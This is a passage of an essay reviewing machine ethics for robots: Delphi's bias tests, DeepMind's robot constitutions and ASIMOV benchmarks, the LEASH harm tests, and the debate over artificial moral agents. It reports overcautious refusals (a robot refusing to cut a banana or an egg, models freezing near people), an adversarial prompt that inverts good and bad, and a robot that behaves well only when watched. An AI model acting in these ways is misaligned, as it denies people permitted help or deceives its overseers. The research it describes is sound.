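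The developers also tested systematically for bias. They paired 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people, giving 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi's answers contradicted 1.3% of them. The rate was about 6% for groups defined by wealth or class, and was highest for poor and homeless people. The wording may explain some of these errors, because many people do not enjoy these rights in practice. When the developers changed "have" to "should have", the error rate fell to 0.2%. The remaining errors still concerned groups such as homeless people and North Koreans, so Delphi had probably learned some real prejudice.

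Delphi's accuracy on cultural norms was also uneven. It correctly labelled a kiss on the cheek as a normal greeting in France and a rude one in Vietnam, but it labelled eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there consider it unclean.

Jiang and colleagues tried two fixes. First, they retrained Delphi with new human labels for about 78,000 queries from the public demo, chosen largely because they concerned race, gender and other identities. This cut the error rate on the first rights test from 1.3% to 0.7%. Second, they built a hybrid system that broke a situation into parts, collected Delphi's verdicts on each part, added verdicts based on ten general moral rules (such as not killing), and looked for the answer that left the fewest contradictions. It did 3.7% better on deliberately provocative questions and 2% worse on ordinary ones.

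### Rules written by a language model

In 2009, some roboticists said they could not build Asimov's laws into a robot because the laws were in English. Today robots run on language models, which work with English. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, therefore uses rules written in plain language. Developers place a list of these rules, called a robot constitution, at the start of the model's prompt, and the model then checks whether an instruction violates any of them.

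The researchers generated most of the rules from pictures. They started with an ordinary photograph of a home or office, recorded by a robot or by a person wearing a camera, and asked a model to suggest a dangerous change, such as adding a chainsaw to the table. An image generator made the change. The model then described what a robot might be doing there, wrote good, bad and neutral instructions for it, and wrote rules to prevent the bad ones. The chainsaw picture led to a rule never to point a running chainsaw at a living being.

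This produces thousands of rules, many of which overlap. In the merging step that worked best, a program adds each rule to the constitution only if the constitution doesn't already cover it and it causes no ethical conflict. In another step, a model amends the rules by generating a case in which following a rule would be a mistake, rewriting the rule to handle that case, and repeating the process until it finds no more counterexamples. For instance, Asimov's first law seems to forbid a robot surgeon from cutting into a patient, so the amended law requires the robot to minimise harm.

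People play a smaller part here than in the Georgia Tech surveys or Delphi. The full ASIMOV benchmark, released with the constitutions, pairs about half a million scenes with 2.9 million possible actions, but human raters labelled only 1,140 of these, all in the part used for evaluation. The rules therefore come from a model's predictions of what people would object to, based on the human writing it was trained on.

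The score is the percentage of cases in which the model and the human labels agree on whether an instruction is undesirable. Sermanet and colleagues tested 339 constitutions on the model Gemini 1.5 Pro, each under two conditions. In the normal condition, the model simply judged the instruction. In the adversarial condition, the prompt also told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, while still obeying its constitution. The aim was to find out how well the written rules would hold up if the underlying model were compromised. A few of the results show the pattern:

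| Rules in the prompt | Length in characters | Normal | Adversarial | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Asimov's three laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 rules generated from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules generated from images, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

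The best constitution beat having no constitution by about 26 points on average, but most of that gain came from the adversarial condition, where the model without rules was bound to do badly because it had nothing else to obey. In the normal condition the gain was only four points, and the three-word constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3%, so most of the moral judgement was already in the model. This also explains why Asimov's laws did so well despite decades of criticism, although automatic amendment made them worse. A model with some common sense can interpret them charitably, which earlier software could not do.

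The top-scoring constitution is also about as long as a short novel, which is a drawback because a major attraction of written rules is that people can read and edit them. The team insists that people should review any constitution before using it, but few care-home managers would read one this long, and fewer would notice the conflict between rules 14 and 90. The 32-rule version scores two points lower but is far easier to check.

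In a live video demonstration, the model correctly objected to using a knife on a hand. It also refused to let someone cut a banana, because its constitution protected fragile items, and an egg, because it classified the egg as a living thing. Sermanet and colleagues consider the banana refusal a failure of common sense. They are more cautious about calling the egg refusal a mistake, since some people think it is wrong to use animals for food.

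### From what people judge to what a robot should do

The egg example illustrates the main philosophical difficulty for all of these projects. Even if a researcher proved that 80% of people see nothing wrong with cracking an egg, it would not follow from this fact about people that a robot should crack one in a vegan's kitchen.

Jiang and colleagues present Delphi as a description of how certain people judge. They do not necessarily endorse those judgements, and they say that Delphi is not ready to be an authority on anyone's daily decisions. This is a fair defence of a research demo, but it is harder to maintain for a robot, because a robot has to act. If designers make a robot stop when it predicts that people would disapprove, they are using the prediction as a norm, even if they call it a description.

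There is still a decent argument for copying many people's moral judgements. Each person's judgement is fallible, but when many people judge independently, some of their errors may cancel out. Designers are also few and unrepresentative, so a robot that follows the public at least avoids imposing the values of one engineering team. Jiang and colleagues make a version of this second point, and trace their method to Rawls's 1951 proposal to look for patterns in people's judgements about cases. But in Rawls's later method, reflective equilibrium, people also use principles to correct their judgements, which matters because a whole society can share a prejudice. Averaging does not remove shared errors, and Delphi's results on homeless people look like an example.

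Majority views can also contradict each other even when each person's views are consistent. In the case of the woman who refuses her midday tablet, suppose that a robot should accept her refusal if and only if she is competent to decide and competent refusals are binding. Ann believes both, so she would have the robot accept the refusal. Ben believes that the woman is competent but not that competent refusals are binding. Carla believes that they are binding but not that the woman is competent. Two of the three therefore think she is competent and two think competent refusals are binding, but two would have the robot persist. A robot that copied the majority on every question would have contradictory views, and surveying more people would not necessarily remove the contradiction.

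In practice, researchers discard much of the disagreement before the robot can learn from it. Chen and colleagues left out the experts' "uncertain" answers, which were 22% of the answers about the pills and 38% about the game. DeepMind dropped scenarios from its later version of ASIMOV if raters disagreed too much about them. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that test the ethical competence of language models, and found that the tests focus mainly on matching human judgements in carefully curated scenarios. There is good reason for this, since a test needs answers, but high scores then come mostly from cases where people agree and are little evidence of how a model handles the rest. The Andersons also used only agreed cases, but they limited their robot's decisions to such cases too. A general-purpose household robot will encounter contested cases even if no one has tested it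 on them.

People sometimes approve of things for reasons that have nothing to do with morality. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) reviewed systems that learn ethical behaviour through rewards, which often come from the values of human experts. They observe that some of the examples look more like learning preferences, such as a robot chef that learns which meals its owner likes. A robot trained on human approval has no obvious way to tell that an objection to lying deserves more weight than a dislike of a food.

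Cultural difference seems easier to deal with, because rules can be set locally. Sermanet and colleagues reject a universal constitution and suggest that each factory, hospital or community edit its own, ideally after a vote among the people affected. One generated rule barred the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision, which would be absurd in most homes but sensible in some clinics. Local rules would probably have prevented Delphi's mistake about eating in India. They are less helpful to people who disagree with their neighbours. If nine residents of a care home want the robot to report every missed tablet and a tenth does not, the home still has to decide whether the robot should report hers. Misselhorn's proposal to follow each user's own values works better for her, provided that her choice affects only herself.

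Each of these repairs also reintroduces the designers' own values. Someone chose which of Delphi's errors to correct and which ten moral rules to add to it, and someone has to decide whether the robot may touch the door handle. Designers need not stop asking the public, but they cannot justify a robot's conduct just by pointing to a survey. They also owe people an argument for why those judgements should govern this robot.

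### Knowing better and acting worse

The newest evidence is most relevant to a second gap, between judging well and acting well. Cappuccio's point that robots may not be intelligent enough for ethical choices was clearly true in 2020. Alfie, from that year, could only take questions in a fixed form and answer yes, no or neutral.

That claim is now out of date when it comes to understanding situations described in words. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents the second version of ASIMOV, which is based on reports from American emergency departments. In one scenario, a three-year-old has a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth, and the model must identify the most likely injury. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% on questions of this kind.

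The same models did worse as the questions came closer to a robot's actual job. The top models scored about 74% when identifying whether a proposed action would reduce or increase the risk. When the team replaced the written scenarios with short videos, accuracy at recognising risks dropped by 27% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 40% for GPT-5. In another test, the models received a description of a robot's physical limits, such as the heaviest load it could lift, and had to point to objects in an image that it could safely handle. They broke the stated limits in 38.6% to 75% of cases. Those models are more than a year old, which is a long time in such a fast-moving field.

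In July 2026 Google DeepMind released its Gemini Robotics 2 models. According to Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, the version that plans a robot's tasks is better than its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and noticing people nearby. It stops a humanoid robot when someone comes close and resumes once the area is clear. A new test, ASIMOV-Agentic, measures what a model does while it directs a robot. According to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, the test covers refusing unsafe commands, predicting whether a task is possible, and asking a person for help when uncertain. Asking for help when uncertain is close to what a thoughtful carer does, and checking whether a robot agrees with survey answers would not measure it.

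Even a good result on such a test applies only to the model. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, points out that ASIMOV-Agentic does not certify a whole system or determine what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

In the most demanding test so far, *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, controlled a robot arm in 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. Some instructions were harmful in themselves, while others became harmful during the task, as when a cat jumped into the laundry basket where the robot was about to put a dumbbell. Claude Opus 5.5 dropped a phone into a bowl of water, and GPT-6 Astra carried a cup of milk over a power strip. Rates of harm ranged from 9% to 77%.

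These figures include potential harm, such as passing a knife over someone's hand, and the tasks were designed to be hazardous, so a robot would do much better in ordinary use. The highest rate, 76.92%, matches ten harmful runs out of 13, so it may well come from the small set of physical tasks. The model probably failed to use what it had learned when it acted, since a model that can discuss moral philosophy has very likely also learned what water does to a phone.

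The team's remedy supports this reading. They added a separate, faster model that looks at the camera images and checks the task, then each action, then each step the robot could not undo. Harm fell for all six models, and four of them had no harmful runs in the physical tasks. The team did not retrain the models that controlled the robot, but they gave both those models and the checker an explicit safety policy. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of safety in robots and other embodied AI, likewise argues that evaluation has to move from the safety of written answers to behaviour in physical space.

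Zhu and colleagues also found a problem more directly related to social understanding. Some models that had worked smoothly in simulation became overcautious with the physical robot when people were present, and had trouble continuing the task. A care robot that froze whenever a resident came near would be nearly useless, even if it did no harm.

So the general claim that robots cannot understand social situations no longer holds, but they cannot yet be relied on to act well around people. Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026) tells users not to use its robotics models for safety-critical work, such as healthcare. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* cautions that the feature that stops the robot when people approach is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

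This weaker claim is a poor basis for a lasting argument against the imitation approach, since a single added layer of checks removed much of the harm. It also mostly concerns physical hazards, such as whether a robot would hand the woman a knife blade first, for which the tests provide good evidence. They provide very little evidence about whether the robot could tell, from her voice and her last few weeks, that she has thought through today's refusal.

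## The dispute over whether to build artificial moral agents

Researchers who want robots to imitate human moral decisions disagree about whose decisions to copy. In 2018 van Wynsberghe and Robbins, two ethicists at Delft University of Technology, asked the prior question of whether anyone should build artificial moral agents at all. They examined the reasons machine ethicists give for building them, rejected every one, and called for a moratorium on selling robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills.

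In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, Poulsen, Byford and six colleagues (2019) replied to the reasons in turn, each writing separately. The eight, who include both Andersons, agree on little except that the research is worthwhile. One of them, the roboticist Alan Winfield, sides with the critics on several points. Formosa and Ryan (2021) later offered a more unified defence in *Making Moral Machines*, arguing that some machines should make moral decisions and that many others, such as toasters, should not.

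### Corti and the idea of a moral role

Many machine ethicists say that artificial moral agents are inevitable because robots are moving into hospitals, homes and armies, where they can harm people. Critics answer that almost anything can harm people. They argue that if every machine that might cause harm needs moral reasoning, and leaking personal data counts as harm, then televisions, fridges and kettles would need it too.

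They illustrate the point with Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for patterns in the caller's breathing and speech associated with a heart attack. Corti shows the risk to the operator, who decides what to do. Lives depend on these calls, so the setting is morally charged, but the operator keeps the moral role and the responsibility that goes with it. Corti is therefore a counterexample to the inevitability argument if the argument claims that machines in such settings must take over moral roles. A weaker claim, that machines will be present in these settings, doesn't show that they should reason about ethics, since hospitals already have microwaves and coffee machines and nobody wants those to do so.

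Fabio Fossa, one of the eight, thinks the example misses the point because Corti is not autonomous. In his view, if a task requires moral judgement when a person does it, a machine that does the whole task also takes on the moral role. A fully automated emergency line would therefore have to meet the moral standards of a good human operator. His co-author Alejandro Rosas disagrees. He thinks Corti remains an adviser only because it is not reliable enough on a factual question, whether the caller is in danger, and that a reliable version could send ambulances by itself under a few fixed rules, much as a cash machine dispenses money.

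Which side is right seems to depend on whether there are enough ambulances. If there are, Rosas's rules will do. But if two callers need the only ambulance, the system has to put one life before another, and any fixed rule for doing so is a moral rule, whoever wrote it. Even the advisory version of Corti involves slightly more moral judgment than the critics suggest. Somebody has to decide how much risk should trigger a warning, which means trading missed heart attacks against false alarms, and a hurried operator will probably follow the warning. Still, the operator can overrule it and answer for the result, which is what the critics want to protect.

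Even if artificial moral agents were inevitable, that would be a poor reason to build them, as Formosa and Ryan concede. The Andersons say the only machines they ever thought inevitable were autonomous ones with ethically significant effects. Sison and Redín (2021), in *A neo-aristotelian perspective on the need for artificial moral agents (AMAs)*, point out that people choose whether to release such machines and can pass laws to keep a human in control. Fossa expects commercial pressure to prevail, since a robot that froze at every moral question would not sell well. He may be right, but a regulator could equally treat that pressure as a reason to act early.

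### When a safe robot is enough

The critics would instead build robots that are safe but are not moral agents. Where guards and sensors are not enough, they would limit where people use the robot, just as people keep chainsaws out of daycare centres. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins add that ethics covers far more than safety. They think calling a safe machine "moral" is misleading because it invites users to believe that the machine cares about them.

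Fossa reverses this last point with an example. He imagines a patient, a century from now, whose illness has weakened her body but not her judgement. She decides to stop eating and let herself die, but the robot that feeds her continues to do so, gently and without injuring her. Nothing unsafe has happened, yet many people would say that the robot has wronged her. The Andersons give an opposite example, in which a robot rightly pushes a small child to the ground, hurting him a little, to keep him from running in front of a car.

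Formosa and Ryan generalise from cases like these. A robot may need moral judgement when doing nothing would allow harm, since a robot that is designed only to avoid causing harm would not pull you out of a river. It may also need it when one person's safety conflicts with another's, as in triage, or with something other than safety, as when a patient refuses medicine. They add the condition that passing the decision to a human must be impossible, too slow, or otherwise unnecessary or inappropriate.

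That condition matters more than the list of cases. A car that has to brake in half a second meets it. The case of the woman who refuses her midday tablet usually does not, because an hour's delay rarely matters much and the robot can ring a nurse. Even Fossa's patient needs only a robot that follows a simple rule to stop when she refuses, and a person who can check that she is not delirious. The merely safe option is therefore much more capable than its opponents allow, provided people are within reach.

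Poulsen and the Andersons both appeal to the shortage of carers. If nobody answers a robot's call at three in the morning, the robot must either feed the patient or not. Sison and Redín reply that we do not have to let such situations arise, and that human judges, however slow and fallible, can at least take responsibility. This is true, but it requires more night staff, and anyone who recommends robots that are merely safe should include those wages in the cost.

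Adam Poulsen, the joint reply's lead author, suggests combining the two kinds of robot. His example is a powered wheelchair whose sensors stop it before it hits anyone. It can let an impatient user who values her independence take over the steering and speed, but it takes control back if she is about to hit something. Always putting physical safety before independence works well for a wheelchair that could hit other people, but it works badly for Fossa's patient, because the robot would go on feeding her.

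Another argument for going beyond safety is that engineers cannot foresee everything a complex robot will do, so it needs moral competence to govern itself in situations they did not plan for. The critics would instead restrict the situations the robot can encounter. Nobody could predict the moves of AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, but this did no harm because it could only play Go. Robbins has since called this strategy "envelopment". A dishwasher is an enveloped robot because it works inside a box, where it cannot hurt anyone. An enveloped driverless car would keep to special zones that excluded pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers.

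Formosa and Ryan object that such zones would leave people exposed to the dangers of human drivers everywhere else, and that a deer can still get in. But Winfield thinks complexity does not especially support the case for moral machines, because every robot behaves somewhat unpredictably in an unpredictable world. How far a care robot can be enclosed depends largely on how many things it can do. A dispenser that can only open a drawer is nearly as enclosed as a dishwasher, but a humanoid that cooks, lifts people and answers the door would need the whole house as its enclosure.

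### Trust and misuse

Some machine ethicists hope that people will trust robots more if the robots can reason about ethics. The critics ask whether people would be trusting the algorithm, its designers, or the way the designers developed it. They also think it inconsistent to argue both that robots need ethics because they are unpredictable and that the public will trust them once they can reason about ethics.

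Erica Neely, a philosopher among the eight, replies that we trust other people based on what they do most of the time, even though they are neither transparent nor perfectly consistent. Winfield thinks an old person should be able to ask her robot what it would do if she forgot her medicine, get a plain answer, and then see whether it does what it said. That might build trust, but he doubts that the trust would have much to do with the robot's ethics. Formosa and Ryan accept that moral reasoning could even reduce trust, since a robot might conclude that it should deceive a patient with dementia into taking her medicine. So the argument from trust supports robots that can explain their actions, whether or not they make moral decisions.

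Some proponents argue that robots with morals would be harder to misuse because they could refuse to take part in wrongdoing. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins doubt that anyone can specify wrongdoing well enough for this to work. In one of their examples, a car that will not start if the driver has been drinking stops a woman who has had a few drinks from escaping a violent partner. In a milder example, an elderly person asks a robot for a fourth glass of wine, and it is unclear whether the robot should refuse.

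The defenders give different answers about the wine. Neely says that a robot whose job is to look after the person's health should probably refuse, that a robot which merely extends its owner's reach should fetch it, and that in palliative care the wine may well do more good than harm. The Andersons would consult the doctor's instructions. Formosa and Ryan say that the answer is usually yes, as it would be for a relative, because we don't normally force healthy choices on adults. All of these answers are sensible, but a manufacturer could not build them all into one default setting. But the car that refuses to start also has a default, which is a bad one for the woman who needs to get away.

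Adding ethics to a robot also creates a new way to misuse it. *Can we program or train robots to be good?* (Sharkey, 2017) describes an experiment by Winfield and a colleague, who built a robot that watched a second robot, standing in for a human, choose between two locations. When the stand-in headed for the wrong one, the first robot warned it. The researchers also made a competitive version, which got to the right location first and blocked the way, and an aggressive version, which sent the stand-in to the wrong location. In the joint reply, Winfield reports that turning the helpful robot into a harmful one required changing less than one line of code.

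### Better judges than people

In 1994 the computer scientist James Gips wrote that few human beings live as moral saints, but that a robot could. A machine would not get tired, lose its temper or favour its relatives. Critics respond that calling a machine a better moral judge requires a standard to measure it against, and philosophers have serious objections to every account of how we could know such a standard. A machine without emotions may also lack something necessary for good judgement.

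Formosa and Ryan think we can compare human and machine moral decisions without a complete theory of moral truth. They argue that a driver who suddenly sees a child in the road acts on instinct, while a car might have time to consider what is at stake, which is better than not considering it. That seems right, as long as the car considers the right things. Rosas argues instead that people mostly know the moral norms and break them out of selfishness or loyalty to their own group, and that designers could build a machine without those temptations.

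Winfield's own experiments made him sceptical. He gave a robot a simulator to predict the results of its possible movements, and programmed it to keep other robots, again standing in for humans, from falling into a "hole". When two headed for the hole at once, the rescuer sometimes dithered between them. Winfield takes this as evidence that it is a fallacy to expect robots to resolve ethical dilemmas better than we do. But Sharkey notes that the robot had no way of deciding whom to rescue first, so the dithering shows a gap in one program and is weak evidence about machines in general.

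The last reason for building moral machines is that the attempt teaches us about morality. The critics doubt this, because real moral thinking depends on emotion, circumstance and evolutionary history as well as on theory. The Andersons can point to the medical principle that their program extracted from ethicists' verdicts, and even Sharkey expects such attempts to improve our understanding of ethics. But this work could be done in a laboratory, and the proposed moratorium covers only commercial products, so someone could fully accept this reason and still support the moratorium.

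### Practice and role models

The critics' most important objection applies even if, as van Wynsberghe and Robbins suppose, there are moral principles, we know them, and machines apply them better than we do. Handing our moral decisions to these machines would still assume that being good at moral reasoning is not itself part of a good human life. Aristotle thought that it was, and that people gain moral understanding through practice. If machines did the reasoning, people might lose the ability, which the philosopher Shannon Vallor calls "moral deskilling".

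The first claim is a prediction that people who stop making moral decisions will get worse at making them. The second is that a life without moral reasoning would be poorer even if every decision were right.

In the joint reply, the Andersons say they want a position between this one and the view that machines should simply replace us. They argue that robots could "serve as good role models for us" if they behaved more ethically than most humans, and that interacting with them might improve our own behaviour. They think this would surely be better than letting people go on doing terrible things to one another while slowly gaining moral understanding through practice, when a machine might speed up the process.

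The reply makes a very good point that practising moral skills can harm other people. A bad violinist annoys the neighbours, but when someone is still learning to be a patient carer, a frail person suffers from their mistakes and might reasonably prefer that they had help. The appeal to role models is also more Aristotelian than it looks, because Aristotle thought people learn partly by doing what a good person would do.

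However, the reply does not address the worry about lost skill. A role model helps people who still make their own decisions. An artificial moral agent makes the decision for them, so they lose the chance to practise, just as someone driven by a chauffeur for ten years does not learn to drive. The Andersons describe the benefits of a teacher, but the machine they defend would mostly make decisions on people's behalf.

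In the earlier example of the refused tablet, suppose the woman's daughter used to bring it. Every day she had to judge how hard to press her mother, when to drop the subject, and when a refusal meant something was wrong. She probably got it wrong quite often. If a robot now does this with perfect tact while the daughter is at work, her mother may be better off, but the daughter learns nothing from the robot's example because she never sees it.

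Even if she does see it, Rosas's diagnosis creates a further difficulty. If people behave badly mainly because they are tempted, rather than because they do not know the norms, watching a machine that has no temptations may not help her much. It can show her what patience looks like at the end of a long day, but it never gets tired itself. (Aristotle's virtuous person is not tempted to behave badly either, but became that way through years of practice that a learner can follow.) A robot that explained its decisions, as the Andersons' design allows, would be a better teacher than one that simply behaved well. The Andersons say only that people might follow its example, and experiments would be needed to find out whether they do.

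Two of their co-authors, Poulsen and Neely, doubt that deskilling is a problem. Poulsen says nobody has ever shown that writing makes people forgetful, as Socrates expected, and argues that people will keep using their moral skills as long as they deal with one another. Neely says she doesn't use a calculator for all her arithmetic. Both replies treat deskilling as all or nothing, but someone can add up a restaurant bill every week and still forget how to do long division. Similarly, a family can keep having moral disagreements about money and holidays while losing the particular skills needed to care for someone who is dependent and cross.

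Formosa and Ryan take the worry more seriously, as a reason to watch which moral tasks we hand over and how often, especially in care work. But they think it would be perverse to refuse to build better decision-makers "just so that we can continue to make inferior moral choices ourselves". They argue that people could still exercise their moral abilities in their relationships, in deciding how to live, and through novels, video games and virtual environments. Sison and Redín object that these are not all equivalent for human development. This seems right, because a player who bullies a character in a game can reload, while the daughter has to go back into her mother's room and apologise.

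The charge of perversity is convincing where a mistake would badly hurt someone else and nobody learns much from making the decision, as in emergency braking. It is much less convincing where the decision is part of a relationship or mainly affects the person making it. In those cases, a slightly worse choice may be acceptable if it keeps people able to choose for themselves. The critics offer no evidence that moral skills fade when machines take over moral decisions, so their prediction is as untested as the Andersons' hope. Their other claim, that moral reasoning is part of living well, does not depend on the prediction, and the role-model reply does not refute it. A robot could be compatible with that claim if it showed people how to decide and then let them make the decision, which is close to what Virtuous Robotics proposes.

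### Keeping robots out of some roles

Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, reaches a conclusion similar to the critics' after reviewing the Andersons' systems, Winfield's rescuing robots and Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", a program that checks a military robot's proposed actions against the laws of war. All of them worked only in narrow settings, and Arkin's had run only in simulation. Sharkey would rather describe the Andersons' work as being about patient reminders and Winfield's as being about safety. She worries that describing machines with words like "ethical" and "humane" encourages people to pass them responsibility they cannot bear.

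She sees two possible responses. Researchers can keep trying to build ethical robots, or society can keep robots out of roles that require moral competence. She thinks the first has some value but the second is more responsible. On her account, a role requires moral competence when the right decision is ambiguous and depends on reading a social situation. Such decisions include whether a pupil deserves punishment, when to stop a child from doing something, and even when to refuse a customer another drink at a bar. Landing an aircraft does not require moral competence in this sense.

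Part of this case, Sharkey's claim that robots had no grasp of complex social situations and were unlikely to acquire one soon, was reasonable in 2017 but is now dated. Today's models interpret described situations well, although robots that use them still act unreliably. Sharkey also doubts that machines could ever develop morality without living bodies, drawing on the philosopher Patricia Churchland's view that human morality grew out of the way mammals feel pain and care for their young. Human morality may have begun that way, but this does not show that machines could not make good moral decisions.

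Her point about responsibility has held up better. If a classroom robot that reads faces very well decides that a boy has been cruel to a classmate, his parents will want to argue with someone who can feel ashamed of a mistake or at least lose a job over it. A more accurate robot would make such disputes rarer, but the parents would still have no such person to argue with. The school could solve this by having a teacher make the decision on the robot's advice, which would put the robot in Corti's position.

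Applied strictly, though, Sharkey's rule would exclude almost any robot that talks to people at home, including the one with the tablet, because such robots will meet ambiguous social situations. The rule is easier to apply to individual decisions than to whole jobs. For example, a robot could bring the tablet but leave a person to decide what to do if someone refuses it.

### Good behaviour without virtue

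Aristotelians have a more basic objection to imitation. The philosopher Roger Crisp uses Aristotle's test of virtue to distinguish a virtuous action, which is what a virtuous person would do in the circumstances, from an action done virtuously. A shopkeeper who deals honestly only because he fears getting caught performs a virtuous action but does not perform it virtuously.

On this view, an AI system can do what a virtuous person would do without being virtuous. It might pass the first parts of Aristotle's test in a thin sense, but it lacks a firm character, which we attribute to people based on their whole lives. It also lacks practical wisdom, which engineers cannot supply as training data because there is no agreed collection of moral truths for a system to learn from. And it has nothing like the difference in feeling between a shopkeeper who gives the right change gladly and one who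 gives it grudgingly.

*Do androids dream of being good people?* (2023) draws a similar contrast between training and education. A program can learn to grade student essays from teachers' judgements about which of two essays is better, without a definition of literary quality, and it could learn to rank courses of action in the same way. The program succeeds if it agrees with the teachers, whereas a moral education is supposed to leave the pupil able to disagree with them and say why.

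Ben Byford, another of the eight, compares the question of whether a machine is really moral with Turing's test. If the machine behaves the same either way, he says, the dispute is about semantics. One could also object that the Aristotelian standard describes human beings, so machines fail it because they are not human.

For many purposes Byford is right, and good behaviour is all a designer needs. The woman with the tablet is no worse off if the robot takes no pleasure in bringing her the correct dose. But a designer can observe behaviour only in the cases somebody has tested. We have the same problem with other people, which is one reason we care about their character. A shopkeeper who is honest only for fear of getting caught will probably cheat a customer who cannot count. Similarly, a robot that was patient in trials because its training rewarded patience when an assessor was present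 might behave differently at night in a private bedroom. So besides a high test score, the designer needs to know what produces the good behaviour and whether it will last. This standard falls short of virtue because it does not require the robot to have feelings or a life story.

Designers also have to decide whether a robot should appear to have feelings. The Andersons think it wrong to fool vulnerable people into thinking a robot has feelings for them. Rosas would allow a care robot to mimic feelings and denies that this is deception, provided that the robot really follows ethical principles. He contrasts it with a person who fakes friendliness to hide an intention to do harm. The contrast is fair, but it leaves out the case in which the robot has no harmful purpose and the old woman believes it is fond of her. She might take the tablet to please it, mistakenly believing that it can be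 pleased.

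## A proposal to design robots for their users' moral development

In *Can Robots Make us Better Humans?*, the opening paper of a special issue of a robotics journal, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Eduardo Sandoval, Omar Mubin, Mohammad Obaid and Mari Velonaki propose Virtuous Robotics, in which robots help people make better moral decisions. Like critics of artificial moral agents, they would leave these decisions to people, but the critics mostly want robots to do less.

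Cappuccio, Sandoval and colleagues (2021) explain in the issue's editorial, *Robotics Aids for Character Building*, that people improve by correcting their own flaws, following others' good example and taking on their habits. A robot cannot do this for them, but it might help them do it better. The traits mentioned in the editorial include compassion, honesty, generosity and the ability to manage anger and envy.

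One existing example is Kaspar, a child-sized humanoid first built by the University of Hertfordshire in 2005, which now helps children with autism and learning difficulties. According to UNSW, it says "that hurts" when a child hits it and "that feels good" when a child touches it gently. Kaspar needs no theory of why hitting is wrong to respond this way, because its programmers have already settled that question. It gives children something to practise on, but Velonaki stresses that it does not replace the therapist, the family or the school.

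Cappuccio describes the robot's job as reminding, coaching and acting as a mirror. Suppose a man wants to drink less. A robot that reminds him might mention his limit at six o'clock. A coach might suggest two evenings a week without wine and ask how they went. A mirror would tell him that he has had four glasses and has been short with his son since the third. In Cappuccio's words, the technology "puts you in front of yourself". Even the mirror, which gives no advice, is not neutral, because somebody has to decide what it shows. Reporting the glasses but not how much the family laughed at dinner, for example, would reflect a judgment about which facts matter.

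### How a robot might affect character

The idea that robots can shape character started as a worry about people abusing robots. A panel discussion of a paper by the philosopher Robert Sparrow, held at the University of Wollongong in August 2017, led Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald to write *Sympathy for Dolores*, named after a robot in the television series *Westworld*. They had to answer an objection from the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh: if mistreating a robot is wrong only because it damages the person who does it, why does this apply to social robots and not to every other advanced machine?

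Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald argue that a social robot appears to recognise its user. They draw on social recognition theory, which holds that people's sense of who they are depends partly on how others acknowledge them. Two people have a social relationship when each recognises the other as someone who recognises them. A car gives its driver power but doesn't appear to recognise the driver. A social robot responds to its user's words and feelings, and the user reacts as if the robot had recognised them. Only the user's recognition is real, so Cappuccio and colleagues call the robot a pseudo-person. But the user's feelings are also real, and with enough repetition they become habits. People use the same habits with one another, so what they practise on the robot may carry over to how they treat other people.

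The authors then describe how a robot that obeys every order could corrupt its owner. It puts the owner in the position of a master, without the wisdom or accountability that people usually expect of someone in authority. The owner enjoys never being questioned and gradually comes to feel entitled to it. The authors think robot servants might in one respect corrupt people more than human slaves did, because a slave's presence should at least trouble the master's conscience.

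Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald argue that knowing the difference between a robot and a person does not stop someone from forming bad habits with robots, because habits form largely below the level of deliberate thought. That is plausible, but their own examples suggest that context matters a good deal. They would not blame a worker who kicks prototypes all day to test their balance, because the worker has never had a social relationship with the machines. If treating a robot as equipment can prevent the bad habit, some owners may be able to prevent it the same way at home. Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald acknowledge that the evidence is sparse and that long-term experiments are lacking.

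Virtuous Robotics tries to use the same mechanism for good. If a robot that never questions its owner encourages arrogance, one that asks "Why did you shout at her?" might encourage some reflection. In the special issue, Chris Chesher and Fiona Andreallo argue that a robot's face and gaze can make people feel morally assessed, and so more responsible for what they do. But encouraging reflection will probably be harder than encouraging arrogance, because people enjoy getting their own way and easily form habits around what they enjoy, while an owner who dislikes being asked about their temper can simply put the robot away. Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, goes further and argues that cruelty to a robot can show real vice, but kindness to one does not reflect well on anybody.

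*Sympathy for Dolores* also leaves a problem open for any robot coach. Designers encourage people to respond to social robots as companions, yet people buy, own and discard them as tools. A coach would face this conflict because it needs enough social presence for people to listen to it, but its pupil can switch it off at any time. Making the robots less human-like would reduce the conflict, but a child or a patient might then not trust them enough to cooperate. Encouraging people to care more about the robots could make them too attached to replace a broken one.

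### The case for the approach

Robots can already support people's moral lives indirectly. If a machine does the laundry and the lifting, a tired daughter may have more patience with her mother. Cappuccio and colleagues call this kind of technology a moral enabler, because it supplies the conditions in which people can improve. They also want robots to be moral facilitators and enhancers, which actively help develop a person's character in real situations. A facilitating robot might suggest that the daughter ask her mother why she has been skipping her tablets. This aim is more ambitious than enabling, as the editorial says, but it isn't always more useful, because some carers need sleep much more than coaching.

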